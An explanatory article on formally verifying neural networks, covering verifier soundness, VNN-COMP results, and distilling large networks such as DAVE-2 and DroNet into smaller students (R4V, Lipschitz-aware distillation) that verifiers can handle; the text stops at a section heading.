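# Distilling Neural Networks into Smaller Ones That Can Be Formally Verified

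## What does it mean to verify a network, and why distil it first?

Formally verifying a neural network means using a computer program to prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and the set is usually infinite or too large to test in full, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most one shade per pixel, or all the positions and headings that two approaching aircraft might have. Engineers want such proofs most in aviation, driving and other fields where a wrong output can injure people.

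Verification time can grow exponentially with a network's complexity, and many networks in use are too large for today's tools or contain components that the tools cannot analyse. Knowledge distillation offers a way round this by training a second network, the student, to imitate the original trained network, the teacher. If the student is smaller or simpler in structure, a proof about it may be feasible even when a proof about the teacher is not. How useful that proof is depends on which of the two networks is then put into service.

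### Networks and properties

Most of the networks in this field are feed-forward: numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other end, with no loops. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Layer i of such a network computes

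hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where h₀ is the input x, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ a vector of constants. The last layer normally omits the ReLU. The whole network is then a function N, and a piecewise linear one. Its input space divides into regions, and within any region, where no neuron changes state, N is an ordinary linear function.

A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. The network has the property if

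for all x, if x is in X, then N(x) is in S.

Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this form in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, with one group of constraints on the inputs and another on the outputs.

The most studied example is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that a network classifies as a stop sign. Let X contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small number ε, and let S contain every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A proof then rules out misclassification from noise of that size around x₀, but it covers no image outside X. For a controller, the property might instead be that the steering angle lies between −5 and 5 degrees for every camera image in X, which makes S an interval. Global robustness applies to the whole input space and is harder to state, because any two classes have to meet somewhere in that space, and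 there the smallest change can move an input from one class to the other.

Proving that a network satisfies a property doesn't show that the property captures what people mean by safety. A network can be robust around an image it misclassifies, and a steering angle can stay within five degrees while the car leaves the road.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a given network has a given property. It can return three answers. "Proved" means that no input in X produces an unsafe output, that is, one outside S. "Refuted" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in X whose output is unsafe, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. "Unknown" means that the verifier has done neither, and a timeout counts as "unknown".

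A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier always proves or disproves a property if it has enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the tool PyRAT by its developers, who say it is both sound and complete for ReLU networks: the bounds it computes always contain the true outputs, and it eventually reaches a yes or a no. A complete verifier can still answer "unknown" in practice because reaching a definite answer may take a long time.

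A proof from an unsound verifier is unreliable. NNV, another tool in the 2025 competition, combines exact methods with a statistical one that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of 200 image problems, it declared 190 properties proved, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reported counterexamples for 29. The two tools therefore contradict each other on at least 19 problems. Bugs can also cause wrong results even when a tool's method is sound in theory. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner, although the rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds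 numbers as it runs the network, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail on the machine.

A very small network is enough to show how the three answers come about. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Since y is the absolute value of x, its largest value is 1 and the property is true. A verifier has to prove this from the weights.

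Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. The first neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron's input, −x, also lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1] too. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds the sum by [0, 2]. The reachable set, meaning the outputs that can really occur, is [0, 1]. The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. It is larger here because interval arithmetic ignores the link between the two neurons, which cannot both output 1 because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Since 2 is above 1.5, the verifier cannot conclude that the property holds. It has no counterexample either, so the answer is "unknown".

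Splitting X at 0 restores the link. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron is active and outputs x, the second outputs 0, and the sum lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the neurons swap roles and the sum again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover all of X and both upper bounds are below 1.5, so the property is proved. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the split would not prove it, but testing x = 1 would refute it because the output there is 1.

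Both neurons in this example are unstable, meaning each is active for some inputs in X and inactive for others. A stable neuron behaves as a linear function over the whole of X, so the verifier doesn't need to split it into cases. An unstable one may force the verifier to consider two cases, and k unstable neurons may produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Thirty unstable neurons allow about a billion combinations, which would take twelve days to check at one millisecond each. This is an upper limit, and the verifier may need to check fewer. In the example, the two neurons have four conceivable combinations, but splitting X at x = 0 left only two cases, because it fixed whether each neuron was active on either side.

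Nobody expects an algorithm that avoids this growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are a large family of search problems with no known fast general method, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Verification is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. One such puzzle, 3-SAT, is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not-b or c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. Subtracting all the clause neurons' outputs from 1 gives a result that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable can penalise values strictly between 0 and 1, so a verifier that decides whether the output can reach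 1 without a penalty has solved the puzzle.

A benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this type of encoding, with up to 100 variables and one hidden layer. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools solved all 100 of its instances in 2025. The theorem describes the worst case, so even networks built from a hard puzzle need not be hard to verify in practice. But it does rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every instance, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false.

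### What drives the cost

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from splitting the problem into fewer cases. Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and corrects the violations as it runs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the method must sometimes split a ReLU into its two cases to terminate, but often does not need to. The leading tools now use branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole problem, split it only if the bounds are too loose, and repeat this on each part.

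Tighter bounds therefore reduce the number of cases to check. If the input z to a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU's output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining its two end points. In the small example, with l = −1 and u = 1, the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the property without any split, because the linear bounds depend on x and the interval bounds did not. α,β-CROWN propagates such linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and tunes their slopes to make them tighter.

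On harder problems, however, linear bounds alone leave many properties unproved. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds, and never splits. On ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, it proved 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139.

Loose bounds get looser with depth. Each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's, so any error carries forward, and large weights increase it. If another layer multiplied y by 10, the interval method's error of 1 would become 10. Wider bounds also make more neurons in later layers appear unstable, including some that an exact analysis would show to be stable.

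How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how it represents its function. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and turns stable neurons into unstable ones, producing a second network that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Its output is one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Conversely, a different network that computes nearly the same function may be much easier to verify.

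The input set matters as much as the network, because a wider set leaves more neurons unstable. In the MetaRoom benchmark, convolutional networks with between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room while the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The input sets are so small that PyRAT solved all 100 problems in 2025, even with networks of this size.

The number of inputs also matters. When there are only a few, a verifier can split the input set directly. Cutting each of two inputs into ten slices makes 100 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image makes 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks.

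Some networks cannot be verified because they contain layers that the verifier cannot handle. Bright, a new entrant in 2026, accepts only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU. The networks in one benchmark of vision transformers, the architecture behind many current image models, have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the benchmark's proposers replaced one type of normalisation layer with another to make verification easier. Another benchmark is based on a database component in which one network chooses which of several others to run. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single network to replace them all. The replacement was better suited to verification, even though it was larger than the original.

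Verifiers also differ in which problems they can solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, groups benchmarks by the layer types each verifier can process and finds that the best verifiers complement one another. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN did comparably well on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, but each solved many instances that the other could not.

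A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed another of the 2026 benchmarks, trained pairs of image classifiers that differ in width and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a perturbation of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one. With a perturbation of 8/255, the rates were almost the same, at 1.34% and 1.32%.

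The timeouts also make it unclear which of the two networks is more robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. In the 2/255 setting, it was 66.04% for the narrower network and 60.28% for the wider one. If every image that timed out were robust, the totals would be 72.62% and 74.61%, reversing the order.

### What verifiers can handle now

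VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems, and it is the best single record of what the tools can do. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the regular track contained 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 instances (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 of them and refuted it in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

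The rules allow six hours in total for all the instances of a benchmark, though a few benchmarks exceed this. Most time limits therefore range from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per instance, on one rented cloud machine. The table shows some of the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. If a benchmark has no uniform time limit, the table gives its total budget divided by its number of instances.

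| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per instance | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft turn advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 6 min | 100% |
| cGAN (image generator with a checking network) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | about 17 min | 95.2% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 84.4% |
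| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80.0% |

The cGAN networks are among the largest in the competition but also among the more tractable, with only five inputs to vary. The image classifiers have a few million parameters or fewer, yet 15 to 20% of their instances remain unsolved. Progress has been quick on some benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN had solved 64.5% of instances a year earlier, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Some of the hardest instances in the regular track are 60 from Kaulen's classifiers, chosen to include problems that had already run for more than 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 63.3% of them, even though these networks had been trained to be provably robust.

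The overall figure of 94% depends partly on how the benchmarks are chosen. Teams vote on which ones enter the regular track, and the proposers choose networks and perturbations with the tools in mind. Some proposers make their benchmarks harder by removing instances that simple methods can already prove, as was done for CIFAR-100. The competition includes networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but it has only 18 instances for that network, and some of those alter a single pixel. A typical proof about a large image network covers a very small neighbourhood of one picture.

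Someone certifying a particular network cares less about the average than about whether verifiers can handle that network. In 2019, Shriver and colleagues tried to verify DAVE-2, a network with 13 layers and 82,669 neurons that computes steering angles from camera images. Neurify, then one of the leading verifiers, ran for an average of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) per property and returned "unknown". Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the networks people want to certify have also become much larger.

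### Training a student to imitate the teacher

An engineer who gets such an answer can wait for better verifiers or change the network. Shriver and colleagues chose to change it. They reason that a developer has a largest acceptable error and a longest acceptable verification time. The error limit sets a minimum complexity for the network, and the time limit sets a maximum. If the minimum is below the maximum, there is a range in which a network is both accurate enough and verifiable. They use distillation to get into that range without giving up what the original network has learned.

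Distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs, instead of or in addition to the true labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the method under this name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), with cheaper deployment as the aim. For a classifier it begins with the scores s₁, …, s_K that the teacher gives to the K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and a temperature T controls how sharp these are:

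pₖ(T) = exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 2 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, which are hardly more informative than the label. At T = 4, they are about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, and the second class stands out clearly from the third. These softened probabilities are called soft targets, while the true label is the hard target. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that several high probabilities for one image suggest that it lies close to a boundary between classes, which the label alone can't show. This information is useful for robustness, which depends on where the boundaries are.

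The student produces its own probabilities qₖ(T) at the same temperature, and training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

L = λ T² H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − λ) H(y, q(1)).

Here y is the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ is smallest, for a fixed a, when b equals a. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second trains it to match the label. Hinton and colleagues found the second term helpful because a small model usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, and it is better to err towards the right answer.

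The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance. The derivative of the first cross-entropy with respect to the student's k-th score is (qₖ(T) − pₖ(T))/T. At high temperatures the difference between the probabilities also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the gradient falls as 1/T². Without the correction, raising the temperature would make the label term dominate training.

Networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, have no class probabilities to soften. The usual loss is then the mean squared error between the two networks over n training inputs,

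L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖N_S(xᵢ) − N_T(xᵢ)‖²,

where N_S is the student and N_T the teacher. Shriver and colleagues train their regression students in this way, on the teacher's outputs alone.

Most of the reduction in verification effort comes from the student's architecture, which the engineer chooses. A student can have fewer neurons, fewer layers and only layer types that the verifier supports. Its training can also limit the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes, which tends to make the student easier to verify. The input dimension is harder to reduce. If the property concerns every pixel of an image, a student that takes the same image has an input set of the same dimension. Shriver and colleagues allow the student to take a smaller image, but the property then has to refer to smaller images too.

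Neither loss guarantees anything about inputs between the training examples, because both are averages over a finite sample, whereas a property concerns every point of X. A student can match its teacher closely on all the training data and still differ from it sharply elsewhere in X.

### Deploying the student or keeping the teacher

How much this matters depends on which network is deployed. One option is to deploy the student in the teacher's place, as Shriver and colleagues intend. The proof then applies directly, because the verified network is the one in use. Where the student disagrees with the teacher, it may be less accurate or may have lost behaviour that users relied on, but it still has the proved property. The label term in the loss helps here because it can correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

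The other option is to keep the teacher in service, perhaps because no small student is accurate enough, and to use the student only for the proof. A result about the student then establishes something about the teacher only if there is also a bound on the worst-case discrepancy, the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over all of X. Suppose a verifier proves that the student's steering angle stays between −4 and 4 degrees on X, and suppose the teacher never differs from the student by more than half a degree there. The teacher's angle then stays between −4.5 and 4.5 degrees, within a limit of 5. If the discrepancy could reach two degrees, the same proof would not show whether the teacher stays within the limit. This inference from student to teacher is proof transfer. Only this option needs it, and here a label term can be a drawback if it draws the student away from the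 teacher's errors, because the proof has to cover those errors too.

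## How much verification time does a smaller student save?

The most direct measurements come from R4V ("refactoring for verification"), a tool that Shriver and colleagues use to search for a network that is both accurate enough and verifiable. On the steering network DAVE-2, the average time per property fell from 339 minutes for the teacher to about 41 for a student, and ten properties that had come back "unknown" for the teacher were proved for the student. Shriver and colleagues ran 2019 verifiers on ordinary processors, so the timings are out of date. Today's leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of sub-problems at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). But later studies have rarely run the same verifier on both teacher and student, so the R4V experiments are still the main evidence of how much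 time a student saves.

### How R4V builds a student

Refactoring a program means restructuring its code while keeping its behaviour. R4V similarly restructures a network, but the student can only approximate the teacher's behaviour, so the goal is a similar test error. The engineer lists changes to the teacher's architecture in a configuration file, and R4V makes those changes and trains the resulting student by distillation.

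The "drop" operation removes whole layers. "Scale" multiplies the size of a layer by a chosen factor, where size means the number of neurons in a fully connected layer, the number of kernels (the small filters that slide across an image) in a convolutional layer, and the height and width of the image in the input layer. "Linearize" applies to residual blocks, which send the data both through several layers and around them, then add the results. Many verifiers of the time could not handle this structure, so the operation deletes the path around the layers and leaves an ordinary stack. After each change, R4V adjusts the neighbouring layers to fit. It never drops the output layer, because the student has to produce the same kind of output as the teacher.

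By default, the student is trained with the teacher's data and settings. Training ends after a fixed number of passes through the data, at a time limit, or when the student's error relative to the teacher falls below a threshold. In their experiments, Shriver and colleagues kept the weights from the pass with the lowest error on validation images.

They recommend choosing an architecture by binary search. The engineer starts by removing about half of the network's complexity, then measures the student's error and verification time. If the error is too large, the engineer restores some layers in the next student, and if verification is too slow, removes more. Scaling layers allows finer steps than dropping them. They also suggest trying several verifiers, because a student that suits one tool may be too complex for another.

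### Two networks and thirty properties

DAVE-2 has five convolutional and four fully connected layers, and the version in these experiments takes colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. The other network, DroNet, steers a drone. It has over 475,000 neurons, takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision.

Shriver and colleagues randomly generated ten properties for DAVE-2. Each property covers every image whose pixel values are all within 2 of those in a test image, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For all of these images, the network's steering angle must be within 10 degrees of the angle recorded for the test image. DroNet has 20 properties, ten for the steering angle and ten for the collision output. Each check could run for up to 24 hours.

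The first case study paired each network with a verifier that could not process it. Reluplex supports only fully connected layers, so R4V dropped all five convolutional layers from DAVE-2. Reluplex then proved all ten properties, averaging 52 seconds each. ERAN, a verifier that over-approximates the reachable set, could not handle DroNet's residual blocks in the configuration that Shriver and colleagues used. R4V dropped the opening layers and two of the three blocks, and linearized the remaining block. ERAN then took just under nine minutes per property, and Shriver and colleagues count 8 properties as true and 12 as false.

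Those 12 refutations are doubtful. For the steering angle, Shriver and colleagues compared ERAN's computed bounds with the safe range. Those bounds are an over-approximation, so they prove a violation only if the whole computed interval lies outside the range. If only part of it does, the correct answer is "unknown".

The second case study used verifiers that could read the original networks but made little progress on them. Neurify sometimes crashed on DAVE-2, so the 339 minutes are the best of up to five attempts. R4V dropped three convolutional and two fully connected layers, producing a student with the same architecture that Neurify's developers had earlier created by hand. Neurify took 41 minutes per property on this student. It produced ten proofs for the student and none for the original, which matters more than the eightfold speed-up because that ratio compares failed runs with successful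 ones.

DroNet was much harder to verify. Planet, another verifier, could not complete any check on the original network within 24 hours. R4V made the same cuts to the layers as before and also shrank the image to 10 by 10 pixels, which reduced the input from 40,000 numbers to 100. Planet then proved one property in about 19 minutes and refuted two others, taking more than 12 hours for each. Shriver and colleagues list 20 properties in their table, 17 of them unfinished, but their text mentions only 10 and gives the refutation time as over 16.5 hours. On either count, Planet still did not finish most of the checks.

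A proof about such a small image can also cover the full camera image if the shrinking step averages neighbouring pixels and the deployed system shrinks the image in the same way. With averaging, changing every original pixel by at most 2 changes every small pixel by at most 2 as well.

### Error against time

For the third case study, Shriver and colleagues set two limits. The student's mean squared error (MSE) relative to the teacher had to be below 0.01, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and Neurify had to decide every property in under three hours. Three of the 16 DAVE-2 students they built met both limits. The table shows these three and some of the others.

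| Change to DAVE-2 | Neurons | Relative MSE | Result with Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher) | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Drop two fully connected layers | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved, 3.6 times as fast |
| Drop two convolutional layers | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| Drop three convolutional layers | 74,045 | 0.008 | all decided, 6.3 times as fast |
| Drop four convolutional layers | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved, 9.4 times as fast |
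| Drop four fully connected layers | 81,345 | 0.008 | Neurify could not process it |
| Keep only the last hidden layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved in seconds |

The 41-minute student from the second case study is not among the three that met both limits. The speed-ups are also less precise than they look. Shriver and colleagues give an average verification time of 5,000 seconds for the student without three convolutional layers, which would make it about four times as fast as the teacher, not 6.3 times.

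The acceptable students are still large, with between 68% and 98% of the teacher's neurons, and dropping just 1,264 neurons was enough to change ten results from unknown to proved. The number of weights doesn't explain the savings either. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of each layer of DAVE-2, which is enough to calculate how many weights each student has. One student lacks four of the teacher's convolutional layers, which reduce the image step by step, so its first fully connected layer receives 55,296 numbers instead of 1,600. That student has about 64 million weights, thirty times the teacher's 2.1 million, yet Neurify checked it 9.4 times as fast.

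The number of layers fits the results better. Dropping one fully connected layer made verification 2.1 times as fast, and dropping four convolutional layers gave the largest gain among the acceptable students. This is consistent with errors in the bounds growing from layer to layer. Depth doesn't explain everything, though, because dropping two fully connected layers gave a larger gain than dropping two convolutional ones. The first of these students has about 0.2 million weights and the second about 4.7 million, so size may matter when depth is equal.

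Two later experiments that varied depth separately had similar results. Xu and colleagues spread 256 neurons over one, two or four layers and found that Planet's verification time could rise with the number of layers. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) found that making a steering network deeper at the same neuron count widened its certified bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7. If the number of neurons is fixed, a wide, shallow student is therefore preferable.

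### Are the smallest students safe for a trivial reason?

A network that outputs the same angle for every image is perfectly robust but useless. Several of the R4V students may come close to this, because three students of very different sizes have the same relative MSE of 0.062. Two of them have 11 and 161 neurons. The third, which Reluplex verified in the first case study, has 1,325 by the layer sizes above. Networks that differ in size by a factor of 120 would normally learn different amounts and make different errors.

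A constant output would explain the match. If a student always outputs the angle c, its error relative to the teacher N_T is

MSE = Var(N_T) + (mean(N_T) − c)²,

where the variance and the mean are over the validation images. The best choice of c is the teacher's average angle, and the error then equals the variance of the teacher's outputs, whatever the size of the student. ReLU networks can collapse in this way during training. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive for all the training images, the output is a fixed constant, and the gradient that could correct the weights is zero. Such neurons are also stable, which would account for the quick proofs.

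This is an inference, and Shriver and colleagues do not report the outputs that would settle it. Comparing 0.062 with the variance of the teacher's angles would be enough to check it. None of the three students has convolutional layers, which might also limit them to nearly the same error without making their outputs constant.

The properties help rule out trivial students, because they require an angle near the recorded one, not just a stable one. A constant student would fail on any image from a sharp bend. If these students are constant, they passed because all ten recorded angles lie within 10 degrees of a single value, which is plausible for a car that mostly drives straight. Shriver and colleagues reject the students with 11 and 161 neurons because of their error, but they use the 1,325-neuron student to show that R4V makes Reluplex applicable to DAVE-2. That result shows that Reluplex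 can read the student, but may show little about verifying a network that can steer.

The sample is also small. Even if the ten images are a random sample, proving the property for all ten shows only, with 95% confidence, that the student has it for at least 74% of images.

### How large is an acceptable error?

Shriver and colleagues give no unit for the steering error, so it is unclear how strict the limit of 0.01 is. The square root of an MSE is a typical error in the unit of the output, so an MSE of 0.008 corresponds to an error of about 0.09. If the unit is degrees, the accepted students typically differ from the teacher by less than a tenth of a degree. The rejected student with 11 neurons would then differ by only a quarter of a degree, which is negligible compared with a tolerance of 10 degrees.

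Radians fit better. An MSE of 0.008 would then correspond to an error of about 5.1 degrees, half of the tolerance, and 0.062 to about 14.3 degrees. These are angles of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels, so a five-degree error would not make the car swerve sharply. The teacher's own MSE relative to the recorded angles is also 0.008, so a barely acceptable student differs from the teacher about as much as the teacher differs from the human driver. Because the MSE is an average, it doesn't limit the difference for any single image.

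A low MSE also doesn't show that a student can do the teacher's job. *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (2026) describes a distilled controller for robot arms that combine rigid and air-driven parts. Using a wider student raised the success rate from about 64% to 78.8% but barely changed the validation MSE (0.0602 to 0.0596). A search like R4V's would treat these two students as equally good. For a controller, the error limit should include a test of the task, such as whether the car stays in its lane.

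### What the student costs to train

Distillation took around 11 hours per student on average. The 41-minute student saved about five hours on each property, so verifying three properties would save more time than an average training run takes. At the same average, a search that trains 16 students would take about 176 hours, which is roughly the time that student saves on 35 properties. Shriver and colleagues did not try to make training faster, but they suggest giving each candidate only about 5% of the usual training at first, which would cut most runs to minutes.

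One training run per architecture may not be enough. Xu and colleagues trained the same network ten times from different starting weights and found that Planet could decide more properties for some versions than for others. A student that is hard to verify may therefore need another training run rather than a smaller architecture.

The same researchers used R4V to generate test problems for verifiers. Their program, GDVB, starts from one network and one property. It varies the number of neurons, the number of layers of each type, and the sizes of the image and the input set, and distils a student for each new architecture. It produced 44 problems from DAVE-2. Xu and colleagues trained five versions of each network and gave nine verifiers up to four hours per problem.

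Neurify did best, deciding an average of 19.2 of the 44 problems. Planet decided 3.4, and two verifiers decided none. Neurify also decided 22 of 30 problems from an image classifier with 48,074 neurons. The tools of 2020 thus often failed on reduced versions of a large network. Generating and training the DAVE-2 problems took 158 hours, and running all nine verifiers on them took 772 hours. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced ReluSplitter, describes retraining and distillation as ways to create such problems that require a lot of computation.

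### Evidence since R4V

In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Barmpas (2020) measured how much could be certified rather than how long certification took. Shallow students had larger certification areas than their teachers, either because the students were more robust or because fewer layers gave tighter bounds. Some of the gain was probably robustness, because for small perturbations the students also did better under PGD, an attack that follows a network's gradient to find misclassified inputs. But accurate students needed convolutional layers, preferably many, and a large number of parameters. This agrees with the DAVE-2 results, where the students without convolutional layers had the large errors.

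Ghalan and colleagues ran a modern counterpart to the DAVE-2 experiments in a driving simulator. They distilled four steering students from teachers with about 107,000 ReLU neurons and verified the students with the type of bounds used in α,β-CROWN. The smallest student has 5,152 neurons and the largest has 101,888, almost as many as its teacher. Even so, the calculation for the road where they used the largest student covered 133 camera positions and took minutes on one graphics processor.

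Much of that speed comes from the input set. Ghalan and colleagues blend a clear image with one taken from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun, so the verifier has to cover only one number, the strength of the disturbance, instead of thousands of separate pixels. They didn't run the verifier on a teacher, so their study doesn't measure how much time distillation saved. The saving may well be small for the largest student.

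In other work, there is no teacher verification time to compare with, because the method cannot analyse the teacher. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) distils part of TinyBERT, a small language model, into a network whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. The method relies on the coefficients of these polynomials, which directly give upper and lower bounds on their values. As with Reluplex and DAVE-2, the student makes the analysis possible.

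All of these savings assume that the student is deployed instead of the teacher. If the teacher stays in use, bounding the difference between the two networks can take days. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) reports a run that took 89 hours and 13 minutes to prove that a student with five layers of 128 neurons stays within 0.6 of a larger network.

Two of R4V's developers later turned to methods that do not depend on an approximate copy. In *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks*, Shriver (2022) rewrites a problem that a verifier cannot handle into problems that it can, so that the results map back to the original. In *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, Xu (2024) identifies unstable neurons as a bottleneck for verifiers and trains networks to have fewer of them.

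## Can training make the student easier to verify as well as smaller?

R4V makes a student easier to verify by removing layers and neurons. Training can also help, even if the architecture stays the same, because the weights affect how loose a verifier's bounds become. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) relies entirely on training. It gives the student as many layers and neurons as the teacher, and trains the student to imitate the teacher while lowering the student's Lipschitz constant.

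Their networks are controllers. At each time step, a controller reads the state of a system, such as a car's position and heading, and outputs a command that determines where the system goes next. The property to verify is that from every starting state in a given set, the system reaches a target region by a certain time and avoids all obstacles on the way. A verifier computes a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then starts the next step from that set. Any over-approximation carries over to later steps, so the set can grow until it touches an obstacle the real system would never hit.

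### Two objectives in one training run

A network N has Lipschitz constant L if ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. Fan and colleagues use an upper bound that is easy to compute. For ReLU and tanh networks it is the product ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖ over the layers, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. Training then has two losses,

J_loss = E[(N_S(x) − N_T(x))²] and J_lip = (L − L_target)².

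The first loss is the student's error relative to the teacher, and the second compares the student's constant with a target that the engineer sets. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of each loss, g_loss and g_lip, and use the angle between them to determine the update. A weighted sum of the two losses would be simpler, but they point out that the weight is hard to tune and that it is hard to know when L could fall further without increasing the error.

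If g_loss · g_lip is positive, the gradients agree well enough for one step to reduce both losses. The update follows the bisector of the angle between them. With d as the unit vector along the bisector, it is

g = (½(g_loss + g_lip) · d) d.

If the product is negative, following either gradient alone would increase the other loss. As long as the error is above a set bound, imitation has priority, and the update is

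g = g_loss − (g_loss · g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²) g_lip.

This removes the part of g_loss that conflicts with g_lip, so a small step lowers the error and leaves L almost unchanged. Once the error is below its bound, the gradients swap roles in the formula, and L falls while the error hardly changes. For example, let g_loss be (1, 0) and g_lip be (−1, 1). The update is (0.5, 0.5) before the swap, at right angles to g_lip, and (0, 1) after it, at right angles to g_loss. (Fan and colleagues print the norm without the square, which is correct only for gradients of length 1.)

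Without the swap, training would neglect L and keep reducing an error that is already acceptable. Fan and colleagues also vary the error bound at random, between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value, to make training less likely to get stuck.

Fan and colleagues don't need the teacher's training data. They sample states, run the teacher on them and use its outputs as labels, so they can also distil a controller that someone else trained by an unknown method.

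### Why a small Lipschitz constant tightens the bounds

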